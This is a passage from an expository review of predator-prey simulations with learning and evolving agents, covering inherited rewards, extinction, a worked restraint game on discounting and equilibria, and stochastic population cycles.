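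Prey that like seeing predators may benefit because the animals' sensors cover only a 120-degree arc in front of them. A frightened prey can end its penalty by turning its back, even if the predator is one step behind it. A prey that likes looking at predators may at least see an attack coming. The researchers acknowledge that fear gave little protection against attacks from behind, and suggest that predators may also drive prey towards food by chasing them.

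In the 2025 version, fear almost always appeared in prey that already had a social reward. The researchers concluded that grouping came first, and that fear did not evolve without it when predators were also evolving. When they stopped the predators' reward weights from mutating, the weights stayed close to 0, so the predators had little reason to learn to hunt and caught fewer prey. Fear alone can be enough against poor hunters because they are easy to avoid, and here prey evolved fear without any liking for company. Most came to find other prey unpleasant.

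Other changes to the world also altered the rewards. Predators with larger mouths were better hunters, and prey facing them evolved stronger fear. When food was scarcer, the prey's reward for seeing other prey became more negative, perhaps because neighbours compete for the same food.

The researchers also replaced the predators with pitfalls, fixed hazards that damaged prey on contact but did not kill them outright. Fear of pitfalls did not evolve. In the 2025 version, more than 80% of the prey died at pitfalls, yet they evolved to find pitfalls attractive. Food grew at random across the map, and because prey crowded into safe areas, uneaten food built up around the pitfalls. Prey drawn to pitfalls ate well and had more young before they died.

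The researchers conclude that active hunting was important for the evolution of fear. But the pitfalls, unlike the predators, stood still and had extra food around them. Testing pitfalls without the extra food would show whether prey can evolve fear of a hazard that doesn't move.

### The runs that ended in extinction

In the runs with large mouths, the predators also evolved a negative reward for eating. A predator with a large mouth probably catches many prey just by bumping into them, so it may eat enough without being rewarded for it. A strong reward for eating could also endanger the whole population.

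In one run with large mouths, the number of prey fell suddenly, and after about 2 million steps the predators died out. Just before that, the predators had high weights for eating and for seeing prey. The researchers conclude that being too greedy was not a stable strategy in this world. The prey's average weight for seeing predators also dropped sharply during the crash, which suggests that the predators had eaten many of the prey that liked looking at them.

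The main results exclude runs that ended in extinction, because a world without predators can't show which rewards predators would have evolved by the end of the simulation. The results therefore describe only worlds in which both species survived, and they don't show how often inherited rewards lead to a lasting ecosystem. In the setting with the most food, both species survived in only 5 of 13 runs.

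Dropping these runs can also make predators look more restrained than they usually become. If predators became greedy in 8 of 13 worlds and destroyed their prey in all 8, the 5 remaining worlds would contain only restrained predators, even though greed had evolved in most of the 13. The researchers don't report this breakdown, so the example only illustrates how the bias could arise.

Discarding runs that collapse could affect the negative reward for eating. Within one population, a predator that eats more than its neighbours usually has more young, so selection among individuals should favour appetite. If greedy populations tend to collapse, discarding their runs favours restraint. Comparing the predators' reward weights in discarded and retained runs, at the same number of steps, would help separate the two effects. In the one collapse that the researchers describe in detail, the predators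 were unusually greedy, which is consistent with this bias.

### Removing the reward

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, removed rewards and never reset the world. They argue that natural environments contain no rewards, and that resets prevent animals from living with the damage their ancestors caused. Their world has no predators. A single species eats a plant-like resource that grows mainly next to existing plants, so eating a patch bare slows its recovery.

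An agent can hold at most 3 units of energy. It loses 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each plant, so it must eat about once every 40 steps. An agent that keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps has a child. It dies if its energy stays at the minimum for 200 steps or if it passes the age of 650. An agent that stays well fed can therefore breed without outperforming others.

The child gets a copy of its parent's neural network with small random changes to the 2,445 weights. These weights never change during the agent's life, but a small memory lets the agent respond to what it has recently seen.

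Hamon and colleagues had to tune the environment to keep it from collapsing, and three of their five runs still collapsed after several generations. In the run they studied most closely, the numbers of agents and plants rose and fell in turn. Some agents travelled in straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed near a patch of plants and let it spread.

To test whether the second group was holding back, the researchers put 50 evolved agents, one at a time, into small worlds with different amounts of food, which did not regrow. Nine of the 50 ate less readily when food was plentiful. At a 5% significance threshold, chance would produce two or three such agents, so the behaviour was probably real, though uncommon. It also weakened under competition. When the agents could reproduce in the test world, they ate more as newcomers appeared, then slowed down again.

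In a second run, agents removed the large patches from the map, and most of the population were travellers. Restraint therefore depended on the landscape that earlier generations had left. With only two surviving runs, we can't tell which outcome is more typical.

### Sixty thousand agents

Bejjani and colleagues used the same basic idea on a much larger scale in their game, which has a population function instead of a reward. Policies again change only through mutation, and the agents' networks have no memory.

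Every agent needs water, energy and biomass, and in some experiments every agent can attack. An attack kills every agent in a three-by-three square of cells in front of the attacker, and their resources fall to the ground, where the attacker can eat them. There are no separate predator and prey species, so agents may or may not evolve to prey on others.

The researchers compared sighted and blind agents in a world covered by ocean. Sighted agents could see the cells around them, while blind agents sensed only the resources in their own cell, their internal state and their compass direction. Each figure below is an average over four runs. Attacks are the share of steps agents spent attacking.

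| Side of the map, in cells | Population, sighted | Population, blind | Attacks, sighted | Attacks, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 1.1% | 14.8% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

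The 14.8% is misleading because it is mostly due to one run, in which the population spent more than half of its steps attacking as it dwindled to extinction. The other three blind runs on that map averaged about 1.1%.

Sighted agents did better mostly because they foraged better. On the map with 512 cells per side, they spent about 26% of their steps moving and 53% eating, while blind agents spent 42% moving and 40% eating. Agents that saw only a three-by-three block of cells behaved much like blind ones.

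Crowding explains part of the high kill rate of sighted agents, which Bejjani and colleagues interpret as a sign of specialised predation. The 63,198 sighted agents on the largest map occupied about 6% of its cells. If they had been scattered at random, a square of nine cells would have contained 0.54 agents on average, so attacks in random directions would have killed about 0.54 agents each. The actual figure was 0.73. For the sparser blind population, the same calculation gives 0.20, and the actual figure was 0.24. Much of the gap between the two groups therefore reflects the difference in crowding.

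This comparison is rough because agents don't spread out at random. Sighted agents may avoid each other, which would make their kill rate more impressive. Blind agents often clustered in corners, where almost any attack hits someone. That may explain why blind agents on the smallest map had the highest kill rate of all.

Multiplying how often agents attacked by how often attacks killed gives the share of the population killed per step. On the largest map, this was about 1.1% for sighted agents and about 1.5% for blind agents, so sighted agents killed each other less often even though sight made their attacks more accurate. The figures don't show whether attackers ate their victims' resources or gained only by removing competitors.

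The researchers halved the damage from attacks, so that one attack no longer killed a healthy agent, to test whether attacking depended on how well it worked. Agents then attacked less often and killed fewer others per attack, and the population grew. Attacks carried no reward or penalty, so the change came from selection.

### Extinction on small maps

The same team measured extinction in a different world, which had a beach and no attacks. Agents without a compass often wandered from the water onto dry land, couldn't find their way back, and died there, leaving their biomass on the land. The total biomass never changed, but in one run nearly all of it ended up on land. Too little remained in the water to support the population, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

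Agents with a compass could evolve to walk inland, eat the biomass and return. The table gives the number of runs, out of four, that went extinct within 2 million steps.

| Side of the map, in cells | With a compass | Without a compass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 | 3 | 4 |

In 192 further simulations on two of these map sizes, extinction was about 25 times as frequent on the map with 128 cells per side as on the one with 512, after allowing for whether agents had a compass. A larger population is less likely to fall to zero by chance. It also produces more mutations, so it is more likely to evolve a way to survive on land.

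Survival depended on the size of each world, not just the total number of agents. The experiment compared 4 worlds with 512 cells per side, 16 with 256 and 64 with 128, keeping the total area and the total starting number of agents the same. When agents had a compass, the populations in all the largest worlds survived and learned to use the beach, while many in the smallest worlds died out. In a large world, a successful family can move into an area where others have failed, but it cannot spread from one small world to another.

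The agents in these runs could not attack, so the results show how map size affects a population that can run out of food, but not whether a larger map would let predators and prey coexist for longer. The collapses in the world with inherited fear involved hunting, and the researchers did not report a test of map size there.

### Comparison with designed rewards

None of these teams compared designed rewards, inherited rewards and no rewards in the same world, so differences in their results could come from the worlds. Still, the methods divide the work differently among the researcher, learning and evolution.

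| | Designed rewards | Inherited rewards | No rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher chooses | The rewards and the rules of the world | Which events can carry a reward, and the rules of the world | The rules of the world |
| A newborn starts with | A trained network, if its species shares one | Its parent's reward weights and an untrained network | Its parent's network, slightly changed |
| Behaviour during life changes through | Learning | Learning | Memory, if the agent has one |
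| Numbers that evolution has to find | None | 4 | 2,445 for Hamon and colleagues, and about 22,500 for the sighted agents of Bejjani and colleagues |

Inherited rewards can produce solutions that a designer would probably have ruled out. A designer would almost certainly penalize prey for being near predators, as most of the simpler designs do in some form, and the prey that liked seeing predators and lived in groups would then never have appeared. Inherited rewards are also easy to interpret. A negative weight for predators means that seeing one is unpleasant, whereas the 22,500 weights of a sighted agent's network have no such meaning, so Bejjani and colleagues had to infer its strategy from its behavior.

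The inherited rewards use only what an animal can sense, unlike the gene-counting reward of Abrantes and colleagues, but finding them takes many generations of trial and error.

Learning from rewards can improve behaviour within one lifetime, whereas evolution takes many. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) argues that learning from rewards in neural networks generally leads steadily towards fitter behaviour, but ignores all other information. It proposes that evolution can then bring other useful information into the learning process, so that learning gradually depends less on reward.

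Learning also lets prey respond when predators change their habits. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, a prey can't change its policy after birth, so only prey with a suitable mutation can counter a new hunting method. But from its first step, a newborn there can do everything its parent could. In the world with inherited fear, a newborn has to learn these skills for itself, and a predator may catch it first.

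The approaches also treat the future differently. In *DIRT*, Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues describe the simulator from the same research group and note that an ecological game has no discount factor, so its agents have no effective horizon. If a family eats all its food and starves 5,000 steps later, its behaviour disappears with it. For the learning prey with a discount factor of 0.999, a payoff 5,000 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. But selection acts only after the damage, and if the whole population shares the same fatal habit, there are no survivors for it to favour.

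Worlds without a designed reward still depend on their designers' choices. The two researchers who studied fear tuned the birth and death curves so that both species could survive small changes in mouth size and food supply, and Hamon and colleagues tuned their world to avoid runaway growth and collapse. A designer who sets rewards can reward predators for sparing prey, but in these worlds the designer has to build that preference into the energy rules. For example, if a predator kept 90% of its prey's energy instead of 60%, it would need to kill 10 prey before it could breed, instead of the 15 calculated earlier.

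## What does an infinite horizon mean when extinction is permanent?

Animals can die out even in a game with no fixed last step, as they did in several of the worlds described above. How much an agent loses when its prey disappear depends on how it adds up payoffs over time. A game with only two states, plentiful prey and no prey, is enough to work out the consequences.

### The restraint game

Two predators hunt the same plentiful prey. At each step, they choose simultaneously whether to hunt with restraint or greedily. Greedy hunting brings in more food but can make the prey population collapse, after which both predators earn 0 forever. The table gives one predator's payoff for the step and the chance of collapse.

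| | The other is restrained | The other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | Earns 1, no risk of collapse | Earns 0.5, collapse has probability 0.25 |
| Greedy | Earns 2, collapse has probability 0.25 | Earns 1.5, collapse has probability 0.5 |

Whatever the other predator does, greed adds exactly 1 to a predator's payoff and 0.25 to the chance of collapse. Let V be the predator's expected return from a step that begins with plentiful prey. Greed now makes the predator 0.25 less likely to reach another such step, which costs it 0.25γV. Restraint is therefore at least as good as greed when 0.25γV ≥ 1, or

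γV ≥ 4.

If both predators are always restrained, V = 1/(1 − γ), and the condition becomes γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 4. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium only if the discount factor is at least 0.8. If both are always greedy, V = 1.5/(1 − 0.5γ), which is never more than 3. The condition then fails and greed is the better reply, so mutual greed is an equilibrium at every discount factor.

| One predator's return | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
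|---|---|---|
| Both restrained | 3.33 | 10 |
| Greedy, with a restrained partner | 4.21 | 6.15 |
| Both greedy | 2.31 | 2.73 |
| Restrained, with a greedy partner | 1.05 | 1.54 |

At 0.7, a predator does better by being greedy whether its partner is restrained or greedy. Mutual greed is therefore the only pure (non-randomised) stationary equilibrium, although both predators would earn more if both were restrained. At 0.9, mutual restraint and mutual greed are both equilibria.

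When the discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.8, the game is a sequential social dilemma, in which each agent is tempted to follow a selfish policy that leaves all of them worse off if they all follow it. Below 0.5, the predators value the future so little that both do better when both are greedy.

A high discount factor does not guarantee that learners will find restraint. At 0.9 there is a third equilibrium, in which each predator restrains itself at random in about 63% of steps and earns 4.44. That rate is a tipping point, because restraint is the best reply only to a partner that restrains itself more often. Agents that start by acting at random restrain themselves about half the time, so each does better at first by being greedy. The tipping point falls to 50% only when the discount factor reaches about 0.94.

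### Discounted, average and total payoffs

Discounting is one way to value an endless stream of payoffs. Another is the long-run average, which divides the total payoff from the first T steps by T and lets T grow without limit. A third adds up all payoffs without discounting until the player dies or the prey collapse.

| Measure | Both restrained | Both greedy | Does an equilibrium always exist? |
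|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 2.73 | Yes, for any finite number of players |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0 | Approximately for two players, unknown in general for more |
| Total until collapse | Infinite | 3 | Yes, if collapse must come whatever the players do |

Fink's theorem gives the answer for discounted games, and its proof relies on best replies that do not jump when policies change slightly. Suppose both restrained predators start to act greedily once in a thousand steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, each one's return falls from 10 to 9.96. But the long-run average falls from 1 to 0, because the prey eventually collapse and infinitely many empty steps follow. Fink's argument does not work when payoffs jump like this.

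The restraint game is an absorbing game, meaning that play can leave only one of its states. Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States* (1989) that every two-player absorbing game has approximate equilibria under the average payoff. Solan proved the same for three-player absorbing games in 1999, and Vieille proved it for all two-player stochastic games in 2000. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) describes the question for four or more players as a major open problem, even for absorbing games.

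In *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, Solan and Vieille (2025) settled the question for one more class of games, in which players earn nothing until the game is absorbed and then receive a positive payoff. Their proof also needs a condition on which combinations of actions end the game. The general question was still open in July 2026, when Neyman (2026) called it a foundational problem in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*. Neyman's results cover every finite game if a mediator can send each player private signals at every step, but animals have no such mediator.

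### Threats between predators

The equilibria so far use policies that depend only on the current state. Predators that remember the past can also punish each other. Suppose both restrain themselves until one is greedy, after which both are greedy for ever. At a discount factor of 0.7, a predator that breaks the agreement gets 2 now and has a 0.75 chance of going on to mutual greed, for a return of

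2 + 0.7 × 0.75 × 2.31 ≈ 3.21.

Keeping to the agreement is worth 3.33, so the threat deters cheating. It is also credible, because mutual greed is an equilibrium. Restraint then requires a discount factor of only about 0.685.

Folk theorems generalise this idea. Roughly, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) proves a version for irreducible stochastic games, in which no single player can prevent the game from reaching any given state. Permanent extinction breaks this condition because no player can move the game from an empty world to one with prey.

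The theorem therefore does not apply to the restraint game, although the threat of retaliation still works there. Extinction changes how it works, because a greedy step has a one-in-four chance of ending the game before the partner can retaliate, in which case the collapse harms both predators equally.

### Training in episodes

Researchers often train agents in episodes, running the world for a fixed number of steps and then resetting it. This can change the equilibria. Suppose the restraint game lasts 500 steps without discounting, and the predators know how many steps remain. In the last step, collapse forfeits no future payoff, so both are greedy and earn 1.5. One step earlier, greed still adds 1 to a predator's immediate payoff and lowers its expected future payoff by only a quarter of 1.5, so both are greedy again, and the last two steps together are worth 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Continuing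 backwards, the value of the remaining steps never exceeds 3, but restraint is an equilibrium only if that value is at least 4. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore greed from the first step, and this would be true even if the episode lasted a million steps. In the 500-step game, greed is worth 3 to each predator, while mutual restraint would be worth 500.

However, breaking an agreement gains a player very little. The best reply to a partner that is always restrained is to be restrained until the last three steps and then greedy, which gains 1.625 in total, or about 0.3% of 500. Mutual restraint is therefore very nearly an equilibrium in a long episode. Learners that cannot observe the time step, or that fail to detect such a small gain, could settle on it.

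### Why a finite world ends in extinction

Suppose a world has finitely many states, the animals follow fixed policies, extinction is possible from every state, and nobody restocks the world. Extinction then happens with probability one. The proof has five steps:

1. From any state with living animals, some sequence of events with positive probability leads to extinction.
2. There are finitely many states, so we can choose a number n that is at least as long as the shortest such sequence from each state. Extinction is permanent, so from every state there is a positive probability that the animals are extinct n steps later.
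3. The smallest of these finitely many probabilities is also positive. Call it p.
4. Whatever the current state, the chance of surviving the next n steps is at most 1 − p. The chance of surviving 2n steps is at most (1 − p)², and the chance of surviving kn steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ.
5. As k grows, (1 − p)ᵏ shrinks to 0.

The expected time to extinction is at most n/p. If n is 1,000 and p is one in a million, the bound is a billion steps.

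Animals that keep learning do not follow fixed policies, but the proof still works if the chance of extinction within n steps is at least p whatever the animals do. This holds, for example, if population size is bounded and every animal independently faces some minimum risk of death at each step.

Extinction is not certain if the population can grow without limit. Suppose each animal in a family splits into two with probability 0.6 at each step and otherwise dies. A family with one founder then survives forever with probability 1/3, because extinction becomes less likely as the family grows. Extinction is also not certain if the agents' behavior makes it impossible, as mutual restraint does. But learning agents often explore at random, which can make extinction possible again. If each restrained predator is greedy by accident in 5% of steps, the chance of collapse is 0.025 per step, and the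 prey last 40 steps on average.

If a predator's species is certain to die out, an infinite horizon amounts to a finite lifetime of unknown length. The predator's long-run average payoff is then 0 under every policy, so this measure cannot distinguish good hunting from bad, but the total payoff is finite. If the chance of extinction within n steps is at least p whatever the players do, the probability of survival is multiplied by at most 1 − p every n steps, which has much the same effect as discounting. Fink's argument then works with blocks of n steps.

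### How long coexistence can last

Two species can coexist for so long that nobody sees either go extinct. Their numbers then fluctuate in a steady pattern that physicists call quasi-stationary, because it looks permanent but has a small, constant risk of ending.

Smith and Meerson (2015), in *Extinction of oscillating populations*, studied extinction in a Lotka-Volterra model of rabbits and foxes, modified so that rabbits compete with each other and foxes can eat only so fast. With suitable constants, the populations settle into a single cycle and return to it after a disturbance. The foxes die out only if an unlikely series of chance events carries the populations far from that cycle. For one set of constants, the expected time until this happens grows roughly in proportion to e^(0.0211N), where N sets the scale of both populations. At N = 500, the populations circle around an equilibrium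 of about 320 rabbits and 220 foxes. Doubling N from 500 makes the foxes last about 38,000 times as long on average.

The plain Lotka-Volterra model is far more fragile. Nothing in it pulls the populations back to a particular cycle, so chance births and deaths move them from one cycle to the next until one species reaches zero. Parker and Kamenev (2009), in *Extinction in Lotka-Volterra model*, found that the typical number of cycles before extinction is proportional to

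S^(3/2) / L^(1/2),

where S is the equilibrium size of the smaller population and L that of the larger. Doubling both only doubles the number of cycles. Increasing the larger population alone brings extinction sooner. In their simulations with an equilibrium of 100 predators and 100 prey, the chance of survival fell by a factor of e in about the time of eight small cycles.

Researchers could find out which kind of world they have built by measuring how the time to extinction grows with the world's size. Bejjani and colleagues ran their largest set of extinction tests on only two map sizes, too few to distinguish a power law from exponential growth.

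Both models ignore where the animals are, but space can help the species last longer. According to the review *Stochastic population dynamics in spatially extended predator-prey systems* (Dobramysl, Mobilia and colleagues, 2018), simulations on large grids settle into long-lasting coexistence. Predators invade a cluster of prey, eat most of it and starve, and the few surviving prey start new clusters. Populations in different regions rise and fall separately, so animals from one region can repopulate another. If the animals move fast enough to mix the species, the system behaves like a model without space. In the 1950s, the ecologist Carl Huffaker saw a similar effect in predatory mites and their prey, another mite species, on an array of oranges and rubber balls, where movement and the uneven habitat helped the two species coexist.

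### What restocking changes

Some simulations, including that of Yamada and colleagues, restock a species that has died out or nearly died out. Extinction is then no longer absorbing, so the proof above does not apply. Restocking can also remove predators' reason to limit their hunting.

Suppose that after a collapse in the restraint game, the prey return with probability r at each step. Mutual restraint is then a stationary equilibrium only if

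γ ≥ 4 / (5 − 4r).

Without restocking, this again gives 0.8. With r = 0.1, the predators need a discount factor of about 0.87. With r = 0.25 or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The prey then return after an average of four steps or fewer. A greedy step adds 0.25 to the chance of losing at most about four payoffs of 1, so its expected loss is no more than the 1 it gains.

Resetting the world as soon as the prey die out has the same effect as restocking it immediately, so predators learn that extinction carries no penalty. Restocking also makes results harder to interpret, since two species may appear to coexist only because the program keeps replacing one of them.

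*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in a model of climate action. It examines how cooperation depends on the speed of collapse and recovery, the severity of a collapse, and the number of actors.

A risk that the predators cannot control also weakens restraint. If the prey have an extra chance s of collapsing at each step whatever the predators do, γ(1 − s) replaces γ. Predators with a discount factor of 0.9 stop restraining themselves once s exceeds about 0.11. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about human societies. In its model, a greater danger of extinction increases impatience, which weakens the incentive to prevent extinction.

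### Effective horizons and ecological time

The restraint condition also gives a rule for how far ahead an agent must look. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. Suppose a greedy act earns g times the normal payoff for a step on top of that payoff, and adds q to the chance of collapse. Restraint pays if

q(H − 1) ≥ g.

In the restraint game, g is 1 and q is 0.25, so the predators need an effective horizon of at least five steps. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of about 100 steps, and will give up a doubled payoff only if greed adds at least 1 in 99 to the chance of collapse. At 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 steps and the threshold is 1 in 999. If each greedy act adds one in a million to the risk, an agent with either discount factor has no reason to stop.

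The longer a shortage takes to follow overhunting, the less incentive a learning agent has to prevent it. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulated world, the discount factor is 0.999 and population cycles can last up to a million steps. In a cycle that long, a shortage that arrives a quarter of a cycle after overhunting is 250,000 steps away, and discounting multiplies its penalty by about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Animals in this world can learn to react to hunger, but discounted reward gives them practically no reason to prevent the shortage.

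The right discount factor also depends on how long each step lasts. If each step of the restraint game is split into ten, each with a tenth of the payoff and a tenth of the risk, restraint needs a discount factor of about 0.976 per step, up from 0.8. A designer who shortens the steps without raising the discount factor makes the predators less patient. *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) analyses games whose steps become shorter while discounting and state changes keep the same pace in real time. In these games, the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium typically depend on the starting state, unlike in irreducible games with very patient players.

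### A predator that learned to leave prey alive

The 2020 experiment by Ritz and colleagues, which trained a single predator, shows how much depends on these settings. The predator hunted in a walled square holding at most ten prey, and a prey needed 100 steps to copy itself. Each episode lasted 500 steps even if no prey were left, so a predator that ate everything early received no reward for the remaining steps.

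In the first stage of training, the predator learned to hunt prey that could not breed, which were motionless at first and gradually became faster. In the second, it faced one to three prey that could breed. After the first stage it hunted about as well as a program that always chased the nearest prey. After the second it caught more prey than any of the hand-written programs, including one that chased prey only when at least two were alive.

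The researchers varied the discount factor and the number of recent observations that the network received at once. Each episode started with a single prey, and the table gives the average number caught per episode. A predator that ate the first prey before it could breed would score 1.

| Recent observations | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.61 |
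| 10 | 1.18 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 1.69 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A longer horizon did not reliably help. With 20 observations and a discount factor of 0.999, the prey survived and bred more than eight times per episode because the predator caught almost none. The table also somewhat overstates typical performance, because the researchers trained 20 predators for each combination and averaged only the best ten.

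Discounting alone does not easily explain the best result. With a discount factor of 0.99, a catch 100 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of a catch now. Letting the lone prey breed and then eating both is therefore worth at most 0.73, compared with 1 for eating it immediately. Waiting for more births doesn't help, because the prey need another 100 steps to double again. Waiting is better only if the discount factor is above about 0.993, or if a lone prey takes much longer to catch than one of a pair.

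The predator may instead have learned a simple rule, such as hunting only when it sees at least two prey. Two other tests fit this explanation. When the prey bred more slowly, the predator made its first catch later. When the researchers switched off breeding and ran the world for 1,000 steps, the predator still left at least one prey alive, although sparing it no longer helped. Ritz and colleagues interpret this as deliberate sparing by a predator that could not know breeding was off. The predator never went hungry and had no rivals, and the researchers leave hunger and competition to future work.

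### Three species that learn when to move

Extinction can also become rare without any agent looking far ahead. In *Decoding species coexistence*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated three species on a square grid, where A eats B, B eats C, and C eats A. The animals breed into empty neighbouring sites and move by swapping places with a neighbour.

Earlier work found that all three species coexist when the animals move slowly, because they form rotating spiral waves. The spirals grow as the animals move faster. When the spirals are about as large as the grid, one species dies out, and another soon follows.

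Jiang and colleagues let the animals learn how fast to move. The members of each species share one Q-table with 15 states, given by the number of prey and predators on the four neighbouring sites. They choose among seven speeds, from about 1/400 of a baseline rate to about 400 times that rate. An animal earns 2 for a catch and 0.5 for surviving a round. The discount factor is 0.9, so the effective horizon is only ten rounds. The animals first moved at random while the tables converged. The researchers then froze the tables and counted extinctions.

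On a grid of 100 by 100 sites, extinction was almost certain when every animal moved at the same high baseline rate. With learned movement, the extinction probability stayed below 10% at every baseline rate tested. The animals had learned to run when predators were near and to stay put beside prey. Neighbours therefore moved at very different speeds, which broke up the spirals.

The 10% figure is for runs that lasted twice as many steps as the grid has sites. The world is finite, the policies are frozen, and there is no restocking, so if extinction is possible from every state, it is certain in the long run. Learning greatly delayed extinction. The study doesn't fully separate the effect of learning from that of variation in speed. A control in which animals were fast or slow at random, in the same proportions but regardless of their neighbours, would test whether the learned choices matter.

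The balance of rewards also affected extinction. Extinction became more likely when the researchers raised the reward for a catch to 40, which made the animals stay put and cluster. It was also more likely when they raised the reward for survival to 40 and cut the reward for a catch to 1, which made nearly all the animals move fast. When one species' rewards were balanced, another's favoured survival and a third's favoured catches, about 68% of runs ended in extinction. The species with balanced rewards did worst, because its prey were quick to flee and its predators were eager to hunt.

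Learned movement also damped the population cycles. The numbers of the three species rose and fell strongly when all animals moved at the same fixed rate, but fluctuated only slightly with learned movement.

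## Do learning agents cause the population cycles?

Yang and colleagues concluded that their predators' individual intelligence was the key to the ordered cycles in their world. But the rules for births and deaths could be enough to produce cycles, as they are in the Lotka-Volterra equations, where no animal learns. Chance could also be responsible, since a run of lucky births or unlucky deaths can push a population of a few hundred well away from its usual size. Later experiments support these two explanations better than they support learning. Populations of animals that move at random often cycle too, and learning mainly changes how large and regular the cycles are.

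Two experiments help to distinguish the explanations. Researchers can replace the learners with animals that act at random, or they can enlarge the world.

| If the cycles come from | Animals that act at random | A world with 100 times as many animals |
|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour | Do not cycle | Cycles of the same relative size |
| The rules for births and deaths | Cycle | Cycles of the same relative size |
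| Chance births and deaths | Cycle | Cycles about a tenth of the relative size |

The last column is for a world where the animals mix freely, so each population rises and falls in step across the whole world. More than one explanation can also apply at once, because learned behaviour changes how often predators catch prey, which can determine whether a disturbance to the populations dies away or grows.

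### Cycles that chance keeps going

Many predator-prey systems oscillate after a disturbance, with each swing smaller than the last, until they come to rest. Random births and deaths keep disturbing them, which sustains the oscillations as quasi-cycles. *Resonant noise amplification in a predator-prey model with quasi-discrete generations* (2023) describes this as a kind of resonance. The random disturbances contain all frequencies, and the system amplifies those that match its natural rhythm.

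McKane and Newman (2005), in *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity*, worked this out for a model without space, behaviour or learning. It has N places, each of which holds a predator, a prey or nothing. Prey breed, predators die, and predators eat prey, sometimes producing a new predator. These events happen at random but at fixed rates. Prey can breed only into empty places, so crowding slows their breeding.

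When N is infinite, chance averages out and the model turns into a pair of equations in which the populations settle at constant numbers. To see what chance adds in a finite population, let x be the number of predators above equilibrium and y the number of prey above equilibrium. With the constants that McKane and Newman used, small deviations follow

dx/dt = 0.409y + noise

dy/dt = −0.22x − 0.1y + noise

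The term −0.1y comes from crowding among the prey and damps the cycles, like friction on a pendulum. The Lotka-Volterra model has no such term, so its cycles never fade. Here a cycle takes about 21 units of time, roughly twice the average life of a predator, and without noise each swing would be about 35% as large as the one before.

The researchers simulated this model 500 times with N = 3,200, which gives an equilibrium of about 1,310 predators and 320 prey. The average of the 500 runs settled, as the equations predict, but single runs kept cycling. According to their theory, the number of prey typically differs from its equilibrium by about 48, or 15%. For the predators, fluctuations at the natural rhythm have about 14 times the power (average squared size) of very slow ones. If N were 100 times as large, the number of prey would typically differ from its equilibrium by only 1.5%.

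The average hid the cycles because the runs peaked at different times and cancelled each other out. Researchers who simulate learning agents may also miss real cycles if they average many runs, or mistake a quasi-cycle for a regular one if they plot only one run.

### The autocorrelation test

The autocorrelation function measures how well a population's size at one moment predicts its size τ steps later:

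C(τ) = average of (N(t) − N̄)(N(t + τ) − N̄), divided by the average of (N(t) − N̄)²

Here N̄ is the average population, and C is 1 when τ is 0. In a perfectly regular cycle, C returns to 1 after every full period, because the population is back where it was. In a quasi-cycle, chance keeps changing the timing and size of the swings, so each peak of C is lower than the last. With the constants above, C is about 0.35 after one cycle, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three.

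Regular cycles with some noise also drift out of step, but more slowly, so researchers need a run with many cycles to tell the difference. They also need to discard the beginning of the run, because a population still settling from its starting numbers produces shrinking peaks even without any randomness.

### Predators and prey that cannot learn

The models that Dobramysl and colleagues review place predators and prey on a grid and give them no ability to see or choose. In a typical version, the program picks an animal at random and then one of four events, each with its own fixed probability of success:

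- The animal moves to a neighbouring cell if that cell is empty.
- The animal dies, if it is a predator.
- If the animal is a predator and a randomly chosen neighbouring cell holds a prey, a new predator replaces that prey.
- If the animal is a prey and a randomly chosen neighbouring cell is empty, it puts a young prey there.

On large grids, simulations of this kind reliably produce long-lasting, erratic oscillations. The populations swing widely at first and then fluctuate around steady values. The quantity V, which stays constant in the Lotka-Volterra model, oscillates along with them, and each cycle takes about twice as long as the equations predict. Changing the details of the rules makes little difference to this pattern.

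As the grid grows, the oscillations of the total population shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cells, because distant parts of the grid cycle independently and partly cancel out. Researchers therefore cannot tell chance from regular local cycles here by enlarging the grid, and have to measure the cycles region by region.

Behaviour can change this outcome even if no animal learns. Dobramysl and colleagues describe a version by Rozenfeld and Albano in which animals follow programmed rules: prey do not breed when predators are near, predators pursue prey, and prey flee. Oscillations of the whole population can then sustain themselves even on an infinitely large grid.

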